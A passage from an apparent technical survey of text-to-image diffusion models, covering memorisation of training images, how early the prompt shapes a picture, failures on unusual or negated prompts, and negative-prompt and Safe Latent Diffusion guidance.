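| Skipping examples only | 0.208 | 0.293 | 21.44 |
| Skipping examples and noisy images | 0.192 | 0.293 | 20.74 |

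Shah and colleagues conclude that without a treatment for the text, the model remains "heavily reliant on the text-conditioning, effectively ignoring the visual content". They infer this from the scores and did not measure the reliance separately.

The size of the collection may explain part of the result. Noisy images helped less as collections grew. With 3,000 CIFAR-10 images and no text, they reduced the share of likely copies only from 53.4 to 52.2 per cent, so a weak effect with 10,000 images is not surprising. The rows with text treatments are better evidence. Skipping examples produced the largest drop, but it also means the network trains on those images less often, so the drop isn't purely an effect of the text. Adding noise to the text vectors doesn't change the images, and it still lowered the similarity from 0.378 to 0.319.

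### Why the seed stops mattering

Wen and colleagues noticed that the usual variety between seeds disappears with a memorised prompt, and every seed leads to the same picture. To get there from such different starting points, the text has to pull the noise prediction a long way from where it would otherwise go. They therefore measured the average size of the difference between the prompted and the empty-prompt predictions over the $T$ steps of generation:

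$$d = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert e_{\text{prompt}} - e_{\text{empty}} \rVert$$

This is the same difference that classifier-free guidance multiplies, so computing it takes almost no extra work.

Researchers compared 500 prompts known to reproduce training images in the first version of Stable Diffusion with 2,000 others that they assumed did not. A test that used only the first step of one generation gave the memorised prompt a higher score than the ordinary one in 96 per cent of possible pairings. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of ordinary prompts, the test caught 76 per cent of the memorised ones, taking about 0.2 seconds per prompt. An older approach generates many pictures from a prompt and checks how alike they are. With 32 finished pictures per prompt, it scored the memorised prompt higher in 94 per cent of pairings and took over a minute.

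This is compatible with Cha and colleagues' finding that the size of the shift is a weak indicator of whether an image was in the training set. Generators never copy most training images, so a signal that identifies the rare prompts that reproduce a training image won't necessarily distinguish training images in general from new ones.

Kim, Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Diffusion Models Memorize*, explain how the copy forms. Their mathematics assumes ideal predictions, and they describe each prediction by the finished image it implies. At the first step the input is pure static. Without a prompt, the best guess is the average of all training images, $\mu$. With a memorised prompt, the guess can already be close to the stored image $x^*$. Guidance with scale $s$ combines them into

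$$\mu + s\,(x^* - \mu)$$

In the toy case where every image is −1 or +1, the average is 0. If the stored image is +1, a guidance scale of 7.5 gives a prediction of 7.5, far past the stored image. The sampling program mixes some of this prediction into the partly formed image, which then goes back into both runs of the network. The input to the empty-prompt run now contains a trace of the stored image, so that run's prediction starts to move the same way. By the last step, both runs can predict the copy.

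Kim and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 446 prompts, with 20 seeds each. For 135 of the prompts, at least one picture had a similarity score above 0.7 with its training image. The first prompted prediction was already closer to the training image for these prompts than for the others. The difference between the prompted and unprompted predictions rose early and then shrank, but it stayed larger than normal for most of the process.

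A small difference between the predictions with and without the prompt can therefore occur either when the stored image is very unlikely or when it is almost certain. Suppose that, before considering the partly formed image, the stored image has a probability of 0.5 with the prompt and 0.001 without it. If the partly formed image then provides evidence of 1,000 to 1 against the stored image, both probabilities are close to zero and differ by about 0.001. If the evidence is a million to 1 in favour, both are close to one and again differ by about 0.001. The difference is large between these extremes. At about 32 to 1 in favour, the probabilities are 0.97 with the prompt and 0.03 without it. Late in generation, the difference alone therefore can't distinguish a copy from an ordinary picture.

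Through the same mechanism, the network can also reproduce a stored picture from a partly formed image, predicting the rest of the copy even with an empty prompt.

### Which part of the prompt carries the signal

Wen and colleagues also measured how strongly each token in a memorised prompt affects the difference between the two predictions. In their examples, changing the two most influential tokens stopped the copying, while extensive changes to the other tokens often did not. One prompt still produced the copy after they removed the artist's name. Some of the influential tokens were symbols or words that seemed trivial.

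These are tokens before the text encoder processes them. Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, examined the vectors that the encoder passes to the image network. CLIP's training directly optimises only the end marker's vector, which therefore serves as a summary of the whole prompt. Stable Diffusion 1.4 pads every prompt to 77 tokens by repeating the end marker. The memorised prompts reported in earlier studies were all shorter than 40 tokens, so for each one the image network received more than 30 near-copies of the summary.

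Kim and No blanked out different vectors for 458 prompts that reliably reproduce a training image, and compared the resulting images with those from the unmodified model.

| Vectors blanked | Similarity to the original output |
|---|---|
| The first end marker | 0.95 |
| The words of the prompt | 0.42 |
| The padding | 0.07 |
| The first end marker and the padding | 0.04 |

The picture kept much of its structure without the vectors for the words, but the copy disappeared when the padding was removed. The words still matter, because changing them changes the summary, but they influence the copy mostly through the repeated end marker. When Kim and No filled the empty places with exclamation marks instead, similarity fell to 0.14, and ordinary prompts worked about as well as before.

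Stable Diffusion 2.1 does not repeat the end marker as padding, and Kim and No also credit this change for the near absence of exact copies in that version. This explanation is less certain because version 2.1 also has a different text encoder, and its developers removed duplicates from the training data. Kim and No did not train two models that differed only in their padding.

No fixed set of tokens causes all copying. Zhao, Triantafillou and Triantafillou (2026), in *You Don't Need All That Attention*, plotted how much cross-attention each token receives. In prompts that produce exact copies, the end marker received unusually high attention, but several other tokens often received more. In prompts that reproduce a picture's template (the same composition with different colours or details), several tokens also spiked, but the end marker received no more attention than in ordinary prompts,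 and less in the early steps. The tokens that spiked varied from prompt to prompt and weren't of any particular word type. The end-marker plots used model version 1.4 for exact copies and 2.0 for templates, so part of the contrast may be due to the different models.

### Strength or concentration

If strong conditioning were the only cause of copying, strengthening the prompt's words should bring the copies back. Joo and colleagues tested this with a method that spreads attention over neighbouring tokens during the early steps. Throughout generation, the method also doubles the weight of the prompt's words and cuts the weight of the padding after the first end marker to a tenth. With a narrow spread, a token in the middle of the prompt keeps about 40 per cent of its own attention, and doubling raises that to about 80 per cent. The words as a group therefore gain influence, while a single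 dominant token loses some.

With the spreading and the weaker padding in place, doubling the weight of the words made images match the prompt better, while copying stayed at a similar level. In one example, a request for a blue guitar produced a brown guitar beside a blue pillow at normal weight and a blue guitar at double weight. As the weight increased from normal to double, copying first rose and then fell back.

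The improvement is relative to other settings of the method. The unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 followed the prompts better, with a CLIP score of 0.303 against 0.269, though its average similarity to the training images was 0.547 against 0.209. Similarity fell to 0.205 with the new weights alone, so spreading attention was not the main reason for the drop. Adding the spreading mainly recovered some of the lost match to the prompt. Spreading itself reduced copying, from 0.383 to 0.331, only when Joo and colleagues held the total amount of attention constant. Most of the overall drop in similarity probably came from turning down the padding, which fits what Kim and No found.

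A further test separated the size of the guidance from its direction. For each noise prediction, the difference between the prompted and empty-prompt versions is a list of numbers with a length and a direction. Joo and colleagues changed one at a time to match their method:

| Size of guidance | Direction of guidance | Similarity to training image |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.547 |
| From their method | Original | 0.499 |
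| Original | From their method | 0.343 |
| From their method | From their method | 0.346 |

The direction of the guidance made about four times as much difference as its strength. Strength must matter somewhat, since with neither guidance nor a prompt nothing would single out the stored picture, but the method's weakening of guidance explains little of its effect. The test does not isolate the effect of concentration on a few tokens, because the new direction combines the effects of the spreading, the stronger words and the weaker padding.

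The method also reduced copying in DeepFloyd IF, which works directly on pixels and uses a different text encoder. Template copies fell from 56 to 29 out of 144 pictures, though the pictures again matched the prompt less closely. Text can therefore trigger copying through something other than CLIP's padding.

On this evidence, copying depends more on how the conditioning is distributed across tokens than on its overall strength, at least in the older Stable Diffusion models. (Kim and No note that researchers have not yet systematically examined memorisation in the newer Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX.) But the original cause is training on captions that each belong to one picture, not concentration on a few tokens. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, each image had a single label, with no other words to share its influence, and the generator copied because each label had only appeared with one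 picture. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the repeated end marker then amplifies the link between caption and picture. The tests with varied captions suggest that a generator can follow its prompts closely without copying if its training captions don't each belong to one picture.

Changes made at generation time, including those of Joo and colleagues and of Kim and No, leave the weights as they were, so the model may still store the picture. Blocking a word can fail for the same reason. Wen and colleagues recount that Midjourney, a commercial image service, banned prompts containing "Afghan" to avoid imitations of a famous copyrighted photograph of an Afghan girl, but that the model could still recreate it. A concept such as Van Gogh's style comes from many pictures with different captions, rather than from one photograph, so many different prompts can evoke it.

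## How much of the finished image does the prompt decide?

Few prompts reproduce a training image. With an ordinary prompt, the text determines most of the picture's content in the early steps of generation, and the network then fills in the rest with little further use of the text. Generators often fail to draw what a prompt describes, but many of these failures are still consistent with over-reliance on the prompt, because one word outweighs another and the picture follows the text in a way the user did not intend.

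### Removing the text partway through

To find out when the prompt matters, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Faster Diffusion via Temporal Attention Decomposition*, replaced it with the empty prompt for part of the generation. They used Stable Diffusion 2.1 with a 25-step sampler. When they used the prompt for only the first 10 steps, a picture of an astronaut riding a horse came out almost the same as usual. When they used the empty prompt for the first 10 steps and the real one afterward, the picture was very different. Across captions from MS-COCO, a standard collection of photographs, this second order gave a worse FID than using the prompt throughout with no guidance.

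Yi, Li and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*. They generated 30,000 pictures at each setting, each in 50 steps, and compared them with pictures the same model made using the prompt throughout. The figures are similarities between CLIP image vectors, where 1 means no difference.

| Steps with the prompt | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | PixArt-α |
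|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| First 40 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| First 30 | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.935 |
| First 20 | 0.971 | 0.986 | 0.744 |
| First 10 | 0.838 | 0.902 | 0.643 |
| None | 0.539 | 0.550 | 0.522 |

The last row is the baseline, since even images made with no prompt score above 0.5. Giving Stable Diffusion 1.5 the prompt for only the first 20 steps recovers about 94 per cent of the similarity above that baseline, and the first 10 steps recover about 65 per cent. PixArt-α, which uses a transformer instead of a U-Net, depends on the prompt for longer. The sampler also affects the result. With a different, 25-step sampler, PixArt-α scored 0.911 when it had the prompt for only the first 10 steps.

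CLIP similarity reflects content more than fine detail. The average absolute difference between two pictures is a plainer measure, and on it Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 0.043 with 20 steps of text and 0.195 with none. The difference with 20 steps was therefore about a fifth of the difference with none, and it was mostly in details that hardly affect CLIP similarity. Liu and colleagues found a similar loss when they sped up generation by storing the cross-attention outputs partway through and reusing them. The pictures matched their prompts slightly less well and tended towards simpler patterns and objects.

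Yi and colleagues explain the timing by the order in which a picture emerges from noise. In a typical image, the broad areas of light and dark are much stronger than the fine texture, while random noise is about equally strong at every scale. Adding noise therefore hides the texture first and the overall shapes last. Generation reverses this process, so the shapes appear first. Once they fit the prompt, the measured difference between the predictions made with the prompt and with an empty prompt shrinks.

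These experiments show when the text influences the image, but they don't show that it has too much influence. Even an ideal network would depend on its caption while noise hides the image, and neither team compared the influence of the text with the accuracy it adds. Guidance was on while the prompt was in use and off afterwards, so the multiplier accounts for part of the early effect. If removing the prompt at step 20 changes little, that may be because the half-finished image already contains what the prompt describes.

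### What the early steps settle

The prompt can change some features of a picture later in the generation process than others. In *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025) began generating an image from a prompt such as "a realistic photo of a person" and switched partway to "a realistic photo of an old person". A vision-language model then checked whether the person in the finished picture was old. The researchers repeated this for about 800 combinations of concept and setting in five generators.

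Style, weather, season, time of day and colour had to be added to the prompt earliest. Age and gender could be added as late as around the middle of the process, and accessories usually later still. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, adding an accessory worked half the time when 53 per cent of the process remained. Stable Diffusion 2.1 reached the same success rate with 46 per cent remaining and Stable Diffusion XL with 41 per cent, so accessories could be added later in the older models. The flow-matching models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, generally fixed the content of the image sooner. *SPARE* (2026), which presents a method for removing concepts, includes a similar test on Stable Diffusion, in which changing "green apple" to "red apple" after the first few steps did not change the colour.

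Newer generators show the same early rise. *CAST* (2026) uses CLIP to measure how well the network's running estimate of the finished image matches the prompt. The match rises steeply, then starts to level off at about 11 per cent of the process in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 14 per cent in Qwen-Image-2512 and 21 per cent in FLUX.2-dev. By then the estimate already shows the main layout.

Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, studied FLUX.1 schnell, a fast version of FLUX.1 that needs only four steps. They trained simpler stand-ins for parts of the network to break its activity into features people can interpret, such as one that is active where the picture shows a cat. They then traced where each feature's input came from. On average across 20 image features, the text supplied 89.9 per cent of the influence at the first step and 5.4 per cent at the fourth. In FLUX.1 dev, the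 text's share fell from 77.9 to 6.1 per cent. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, it fell only from 91.5 to 36.1 per cent, so the text still had substantial influence at the end.

These percentages measure influence on individual features inside the network, not shares of the finished picture. A test that suppressed the text features for "cat" during generation is more informative. Suppressing them in the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2 per cent of pictures, while doing so in the last two steps never removed it.

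### The end-of-text token

In the older Stable Diffusion models, much of this early influence comes through the repeated end marker, as Kim and No found for memorised prompts. Yi and colleagues had already found something similar for ordinary prompts in Stable Diffusion 1.5. In 3,000 pairs of prompts, they combined the words of one prompt with the end markers of the other. On three automatic measures, the pictures tended to match the prompt that supplied the end markers better than the one that supplied the words.

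One pair of prompts was "a blue bird" and "a brown chair". The object in the picture followed the end markers, though a colour from the words sometimes survived. Yi and colleagues suggest that this happens because a colour needn't conflict with the shape the end markers have set. The end markers had their effect early, since using the other prompt's end markers for only the first few steps, and then restoring the original ones, worked nearly as well as using them throughout.

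Each end marker can contain information from the whole prompt, so an artist's name reaches the image network through the end markers as well as through its own tokens. A short prompt has far more end markers than words, and another test by Yi and colleagues suggests that the number of end markers matters.

Attention weight is also a poor guide to influence for the start marker. The marker receives more than 90 per cent of the cross-attention weight, but it contains nothing about the prompt because it comes before every word.

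The finding does not carry over directly to newer designs. *SHIFT* (2026) describes FLUX.1 as taking one vector per token from a different text encoder, T5, and a single vector from CLIP that summarises the prompt. The network combines that summary with the step number and uses the result to adjust its calculations throughout. It therefore still receives a separate summary of the whole prompt, but as one vector instead of dozens of repeated tokens.

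### When the picture departs from the prompt

Image generators can rely heavily on the prompt and still produce pictures that don't match it. *Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts* (Huberman, Patashnik and colleagues, 2026) gives examples. When prompted for a butterfly in a bee's hive, FLUX.1 dev often draws a butterfly on a flower. The prompt doesn't contradict itself, but butterflies usually appear with flowers in the training pictures, and a flower doesn't fit inside a hive.

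GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated how well pictures matched their prompts on a scale from 20 to 100. On 500 prompts that defy common sense, FLUX.1 dev averaged 78.9 and Stable Diffusion 3 averaged 82.6. On a subset of 100 prompts chosen for difficulty, they averaged 44.3 and 55.7. The models therefore fail severely on some prompts, but such failures are not typical of unusual prompts in general.

One remedy is to change the prompt during generation. For a 50-step image of a lion doing a handstand, the prompt describes a man doing a handstand for the first four steps, a man in a lion costume for the next two, and the lion for the rest. With prompts staged like this, FLUX.1 dev's score on the difficult subset rose to 62.1. Ordinary prompting seems to fail because the word "lion" affects not only the animal but also the pose, which forms early. The text can still turn the man into a lion after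 the pose is in place.

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Correlation-Induced Misalignment in the Stable Diffusion Workflow for Text-to-Image Generation*, traced a similar failure to the text encoder. Given "rusty tracks with an old train", Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew the tracks but left out the train. Given "an old train with rusty tracks", it drew both, and it could also draw each of them alone. In the first prompt, the vector for "train" took in slightly more from "tracks" than from "train" itself, with attention weights of 0.061 and 0.055. In the image network, both words then attended to nearly the same regions.

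Tong and colleagues retrained part of the text encoder to weaken the link between the two words. The train reappeared without any change to the image network, so that network could evidently draw the scene already. They also kept the original encoder for the empty-prompt prediction, which strengthened the effect. In a small user study, ratings of how well the images matched the prompt rose from 1.86 to 3.60 out of 5.

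The same competition between words affects colour. Mazur and colleagues gave FLUX.1 schnell eight prompts for things in unusual colours, such as a white stop sign or a blue pomegranate, with 30 seeds each. The requested colour appeared in only 36.2 per cent of the pictures, and 62.9 per cent still showed the usual red. Inside the network, the words "stop sign" promoted red while "white" counteracted it. Suppressing the network's feature for red areas raised the success rate to 56.2 per cent. Also suppressing three text features associated with red raised it to 82.1 per cent, but ruined the object in 13.8 per cent of the pictures. The prompt for a blue strawberry failed every time, presumably because redness helps make a strawberry recognisable.

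The problem persists in more recent systems. Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?*, wrote 1,092 scenarios in three versions. The first follows the real world, the second changes a law of nature and describes the visible result, and the third changes the law and leaves the generator to work out the result. Every generator did worse on the altered versions, including FLUX.2-dev, Qwen-Image, GPT-Image-1.5 and Nano Banana Pro, though the best commercial systems held up well. SANA 1.5, an open model, scored 0.82, 0.35 and 0.23 out of 1 on the three versions. (Lei and colleagues set the altered scores to zero whenever a generator had failed the ordinary version, which makes the drop look somewhat larger.)

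Qwen-Image did well on the ordinary scenes but kept less of its score on the altered ones than some weaker models did. Replacing common nouns with descriptions of the same things improved the results, which suggests that the generators were not simply ignoring the text. A familiar noun may push a generator toward a familiar picture more than a description does.

These cases are weak evidence that generators rely too little on text. The flower, the missing train and the red stop sign all depend on which words the prompt contains, and in the last two the researchers changed the outcome by altering how the network processes the text. *TSGate* (2026) provides better evidence of under-reliance. In the diffusion transformers it covers, image regions attend significantly less to the text in the early steps when the prompt is unusual. But this result is based on attention weights, which can mislead,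 as the start marker shows.

### How much depends on the seed

A prompt's success also depends on the noise that generation starts from. In *TIAM*, Grimal, Le Borgne and colleagues (2024) prompted six generator set-ups for photographs of everyday objects and checked the results with an object detector. With one object in the prompt, at least 95 per cent of pictures were correct. With two, the figure ranged from 41 per cent for Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 65 per cent for Stable Diffusion 2 with an add-on that boosts attention to the named objects.

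All 552 ordered pairs of objects were tested with the same 64 seeds, which gave a success rate for each seed. In every set-up, the success rate varied more between seeds than the average rate varied between set-ups. Some starting noise tended not to turn into two objects, whatever the objects were. A seed that worked well in one model did not necessarily work in another, so the effect depends on how a particular network handles the noise, not on the noise alone. In a few examples, good seeds also helped with objects outside the test, such as a tiger and a surfboard.

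Word order also mattered. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the object named first appeared in 80 per cent of the pictures and the one named second in 60 per cent. Both appeared in 41 per cent, compared with the 48 per cent expected if they had appeared independently, so the presence of one seems to have made the other slightly less likely. The left-to-right encoder may contribute to the bias towards the first object, but DeepFloyd IF showed the same bias with a T5 encoder, in which the encoding of each word can depend on all the others. Grimal and colleagues suspect that caption writers tend to mention the most important thing first.

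These results date from early 2024, and many recent generators have nearly the opposite problem. According to *Breaking the Lock-in* (2026), different seeds often produce similar compositions for the same prompt, and the similarity appears during the early steps. Stronger prompt reliance may explain this, but other parts of the training can also cause it. *TwinFlow* (2025) compares two sped-up versions of Qwen-Image by the average visual distance between four pictures of the same prompt. In one-step generation, the distance was 0.30 for Qwen-Image-Lightning and 0.50 for TwinFlow's own version. Because both use the same base model, the difference presumably comes from how their developers sped them up and not from the original captions.

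Similar pictures can also all be wrong in the same way. Neither comparison measures how often each seed produces what the prompt describes, so we can't tell from them whether the effect that Grimal and colleagues measured has shrunk in newer models.

### Concepts that enter without being named

The failed prompts are consistent with the experiments that remove text. The text has most of the influence early in generation, but a word brings in more than its dictionary meaning. Huberman and colleagues note that "a duck" almost always produces water and "a polar bear" produces snow. In "a howling wolf", the model's attention links "howling" to the moon as well as to the wolf's mouth. When the prompt puts a howling wolf and a flying bat at midday, the first steps still lay out a night scene with a moon, and the later steps can't undo it. Starting with a dog and a bird, then switching to the wolf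 and the bat, keeps the daylight.

Changing the prompt partway through generation can add an object later if the object suits the scene already forming. Sammani and colleagues found that a baby could be added later to a playground than to a bus stop, and hospital scrubs later to a hospital than to a street. Presumably a half-finished playground already contains much of what a picture with a baby needs, so the new prompt has less to change.

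The evidence shows that the text's influence is poorly divided among its words, with familiar pairings outweighing explicit requests, and that the image supplies much of what the text leaves unspecified. It does not show that generators rely too much on text overall.

For concept erasure, this means the target concept may appear even when the prompt doesn't name it. Someone who wanted to remove moons from a generator and tested it only on prompts containing "moon" would miss the moon that appears with "howling". Mazur and colleagues found that a baseball bat similarly depends on both its name and related words. Suppressing five features that respond to the words "baseball bat" removed or replaced the bat in only 45.8 per cent of pictures. Suppressing five others, which respond to related words such as "batter" and "glove", usually left a plain wooden stick. Suppressing both sets left a recognisable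 object in only 2.1 per cent of pictures.

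## Why does asking for something to be left out often fail?

If a generator adds a moon to every picture of a howling wolf, writing "no moon" in the prompt often doesn't remove it. This is because naming a thing gives the image network the vector for that thing, and words such as "no", "without" or "forget" barely change the vector. Negative prompts, which put the unwanted thing in a separate text input, work better but still often fail.

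### Telling a generator to forget

In *Why Instruction-Based Unlearning Fails in Diffusion Models?*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) prompted image generators to forget anything about a concept, such as Vincent van Gogh, and then draw it. Language models can respond to such instructions, but the image generators kept drawing the concept.

To find out why, researchers used the CLIP text encoder from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to turn prompts about ten concepts into vectors. They compared each vector with that of a plain phrase such as "a photo of" the concept. Adding an instruction to forget the concept lowered the similarity by only 0.045 on average. Much of that drop probably came from the rewording, because a control prompt that merely repeated the concept had about the same similarity. Deleting the concept's name lowered the similarity by 0.241, more than five times as much.

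The images hardly changed. With eight images per concept for each kind of prompt, CLIP's score for how well the images matched the concept fell by 0.0006 on average. Inside the image network, the instruction words received some cross-attention, but the concept words kept almost all of theirs.

In the main test, the first sentence of the prompt says to forget a concept and the second asks for it, so a picture of Van Gogh is a reasonable response. In a fairer version, Zhang and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion XL for an image that used nothing associated with Van Gogh. The results still resembled the painter or his work, but the paper gives only a few examples. The researchers also note that their study covers few concepts and models, and that its conclusions may not extend beyond CLIP-style encoders.

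### Why a negated word still counts

CLIP learned from captions that mostly describe what a picture shows. The word "lamp" in a caption is therefore good evidence that the picture contains a lamp, while "without" is presumably too rare to affect training much. As a result, training does little to make the encoder place "a desk without a lamp" far from "a desk with a lamp".

Cross-attention weights are always positive, so no token can reverse the sign of another token's value. In the prompt "a room without a lamp", "without" can cancel "lamp" only if the encoder has already changed the vector for "lamp", or if later layers have learned to combine the two. Mentioning something can even make it more likely to appear. *VSF* (Guo and Du, 2025) reports that asking for a scientist who is not wearing glasses sometimes produces glasses more often than asking only for a scientist.

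If the text vector is the problem, changing it should help. *SpaceVLM* (2025) tests this by removing the unwanted concept from the CLIP vector before it reaches the image network. On 107 prompts containing negations, this improved accuracy by up to 37 per cent. The generator was GALIP, which takes a single vector for the whole prompt and isn't a diffusion model, so the method would need changes to work in Stable Diffusion.

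How well a negation works also depends on the rest of the prompt. In *Negation without Confusion*, Park, Singh and colleagues (2026) show that "a bakery with no bread" still produces bread, while bread is easy to exclude from an ordinary room. The word "bakery" leads generators to add bread, much as "howling" leads them to add the moon. They also scored several generators on different wordings of the negation by checking the answers to questions about the finished picture, with 1 as the best score.

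| Wording | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion XL | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "without" | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "missing" | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| "empty" | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| "no" | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| "nobody" | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.81 |

Three of the four generators did far better with "no" than with "without", though the two words mean much the same. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 still did poorly with "without", even though they have a T5 encoder as well as CLIP. Some of the differences may come from the scenes rather than the words, and some words were probably tested with few prompts, since scores fall on simple fractions such as a quarter.

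One remedy changes only the text vectors. For "a shoe without laces", a language model writes descriptions of lace-up shoes and of slip-on shoes. The method then shifts the prompt's vectors towards the slip-on descriptions and away from the lace-up ones. This raised FLUX.1's average score from 0.66 to 0.84. The image network could therefore already draw many of these scenes when the text described what should be there instead.

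### Pushing away from a negative prompt

A negative prompt names the unwanted thing without any word for "no". It takes the place of the empty prompt in the guidance formula:

$$e = e_{\text{negative}} + s\,(e_{\text{prompt}} - e_{\text{negative}})$$

Suppose the prompt is "a desk" and the negative prompt is "lamp", and one number in the noise prediction is 0.5 for "a desk", 0.6 for "lamp" and 0.2 for the empty prompt. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the result is 0.6 + 7.5 × (0.5 − 0.6) = −0.15. With the empty prompt in place of "lamp", it would be 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 2.45. The negative prompt moves the result away from the lamp's value and past the desk's. The strong link between a word and its picture is useful here, because the sampling program uses it to find the direction to avoid.

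Negative prompts often take effect late. In *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked the cross-attention of individual words in Stable Diffusion 2 over 30 steps. When "glasses" was part of an ordinary prompt for a woman with glasses, the word's attention focused on her face within the first four steps, but when it was a negative prompt, this didn't happen until the eighth.

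The delay occurs because the two runs of the network share only the partly formed image. The run with the negative prompt receives the word "glasses" but not the word "woman", so it can't place the glasses on her face until the other run starts to draw it. Once the face starts to form, both predictions contain glasses in the same place and the subtraction cancels them. In one failed attempt to remove a potted plant, the negative prompt attended to the right corner only at step 8, when the plant was almost fully formed.

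Starting a negative prompt earlier can add the object it was meant to exclude. When Ban and colleagues used "glasses" as a negative prompt for only the first few steps, glasses appeared in a picture that would otherwise have had none. They argue that subtracting an object's shape from a blank background still leaves a shape there, which the model may then develop into the object. Successive noise predictions are also very similar, so the image keeps moving toward the object after the negative prompt is removed.

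They therefore used the negative prompt only from step 5 to step 15 and compared this with using it throughout. They tried to remove an object that the generator had drawn, using 1,000 captions from each of six collections and five seeds per caption. GPT-4V, a vision-language model, classified the object as removed in 63 per cent of cases with the full negative prompt and 54 per cent with the shorter one. Human judges did so in 80 and 65 per cent of cases. (The table's caption lists the two methods in the opposite order, but the ratios in the table fit only this reading.) However, the shorter version usually stayed closer to the original picture.

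### Correcting only where it seems necessary

An ordinary negative prompt affects the whole noise prediction, whether or not the unwanted thing is appearing. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) makes three predictions at each step: one with the user's prompt, one with an empty prompt and one with a list of unwanted content such as "violence", "nudity" and "cruelty". It then subtracts an extra safety term, but only from the numbers in the noise prediction where the user's prompt seems to be leading towards that content.

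The method corrects a number only when the prompted prediction minus the unsafe one falls below a threshold. In the earlier example, with the unsafe prediction in place of the one for "lamp", the difference is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. This is below a threshold of 0.01, so the method would correct the number. If the unsafe prediction were 0.3, the difference would be 0.2 and the number would stay at 2.45, as with ordinary guidance.

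The method can also start after some steps, so that the layout forms first. Schramowski and colleagues propose four strengths, which differ in this delay, the threshold and the size of the correction. They tested them on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 4,703 prompts from real users, making ten images per prompt. The prompts were likely to produce disturbing or sexual images, but only 1.5 per cent contained toxic language, so a filter for bad words would have missed nearly all of them.

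| Setting | Steps before correction starts | Images flagged as inappropriate | FID on ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | 39% | 14.43 |
| Ordinary negative prompt | 0 | 18% | not reported |
| Weak | 15 | 29% | 15.81 |
| Medium | 10 | 19% | 16.90 |
| Strong | 7 | 13% | 18.28 |
| Maximum | 0 | 9% | 18.76 |

The classifiers' false-alarm rate roughly matched the 9 per cent in the last row, so the maximum setting may have removed nearly all of the content. That setting also changed the pictures most. The weak setting could remove spatters of blood but not severe injuries. When the original showed nudity, the medium setting tended to add a bikini, and the stronger ones added progressively more clothing. In a user study, people judged about 63 per cent of the corrected pictures to be at least as good as the originals at every strength, so the rise in FID may exaggerate the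 visible damage.

A weak correction leaves the unwanted content in place, while a strong one also suppresses harmless features. Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, attribute this trade-off to combining many kinds of harm in a single text signal. They also warn that the usual scores come from classifiers that only decide whether an image is safe, and that these often accept pictures that are meaningless noise. A low share of flagged images therefore needs a separate check that the pictures are still usable.

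Safe Latent Diffusion works because the generator has already learned what the unwanted content looks like. It doesn't change the model's weights, and anyone running the model can leave it out.

### Exclusions in newer generators

In tests from 2025 and 2026, Qwen-Image and FLUX.2 still often drew what the prompt excluded, even though they encode the prompt with language models instead of CLIP. Generators built into chat assistants do better, but they also fail on hard cases.

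*NegT2IBench*, by Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026), compares matched prompts such as "a red cup" and "a non-red cup". A picture passes only if it contains the cup, so a generator can't succeed by leaving the cup out. Nine of eleven generator set-ups did worse on a single negated statement than on a single positive one. FLUX.2-dev scored 76.3 per cent on positive statements and 42.6 per cent on negated ones, and Qwen-Image scored 67.5 and 35.2 per cent. The two exceptions were versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which already did poorly on the positive statements.

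Colour shows the problem most clearly. Average accuracy was 85.0 per cent for prompts that specified a colour and 31.3 per cent for prompts that excluded one. The benchmark has ten colours, so a generator that drew every object correctly and coloured it at random would pass a "non-red" prompt about nine times in ten. Naming the forbidden colour evidently made that colour far more likely to appear. This is good evidence that the generators rely too much on one word at the expense of the sentence's meaning, although Elfatairy and colleagues did not run the obvious control, a prompt for the same object with no colour mentioned.

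Spatial relations suffered less, with accuracy for "near" and "far from" falling from 45.8 to 43.2 per cent. Negated statements about which object is in front scored slightly higher than positive ones, but largely because the automatic checker marked a negated statement correct whenever it couldn't determine which object was in front.

With NegationCLIP, a text encoder trained to handle negation, Stable Diffusion 1.5's accuracy on a single negated statement rose only from 44.1 to 44.3 per cent. The two runs used different guidance scales, so the comparison doesn't isolate the encoder's effect. The image network had learned to draw from the original encoder's vectors and may not be able to make much use of a new vector for "not red". The more successful changes to text vectors removed the unwanted concept or moved the prompt towards an ordinary description of its absence.

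*T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (Gautam, Bharati and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of negated prompts. The test pairs a prompt that includes something with one that excludes it, generates an image from each, and uses three image-recognition models to estimate how strongly the thing appears. The score is the difference between the estimates for the two images, so 1 would be perfect and 0 means the negation made no difference. FLUX.2, Qwen-Image-2512 and a fast version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large all scored below 0.04 on about 152,000 pairs each. On a smaller shared set of prompts, GPT-Image-1.5 scored 0.093 and the three open models averaged 0.027. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image had a similar advantage over the open models, but Midjourney v7 did no better than they did.

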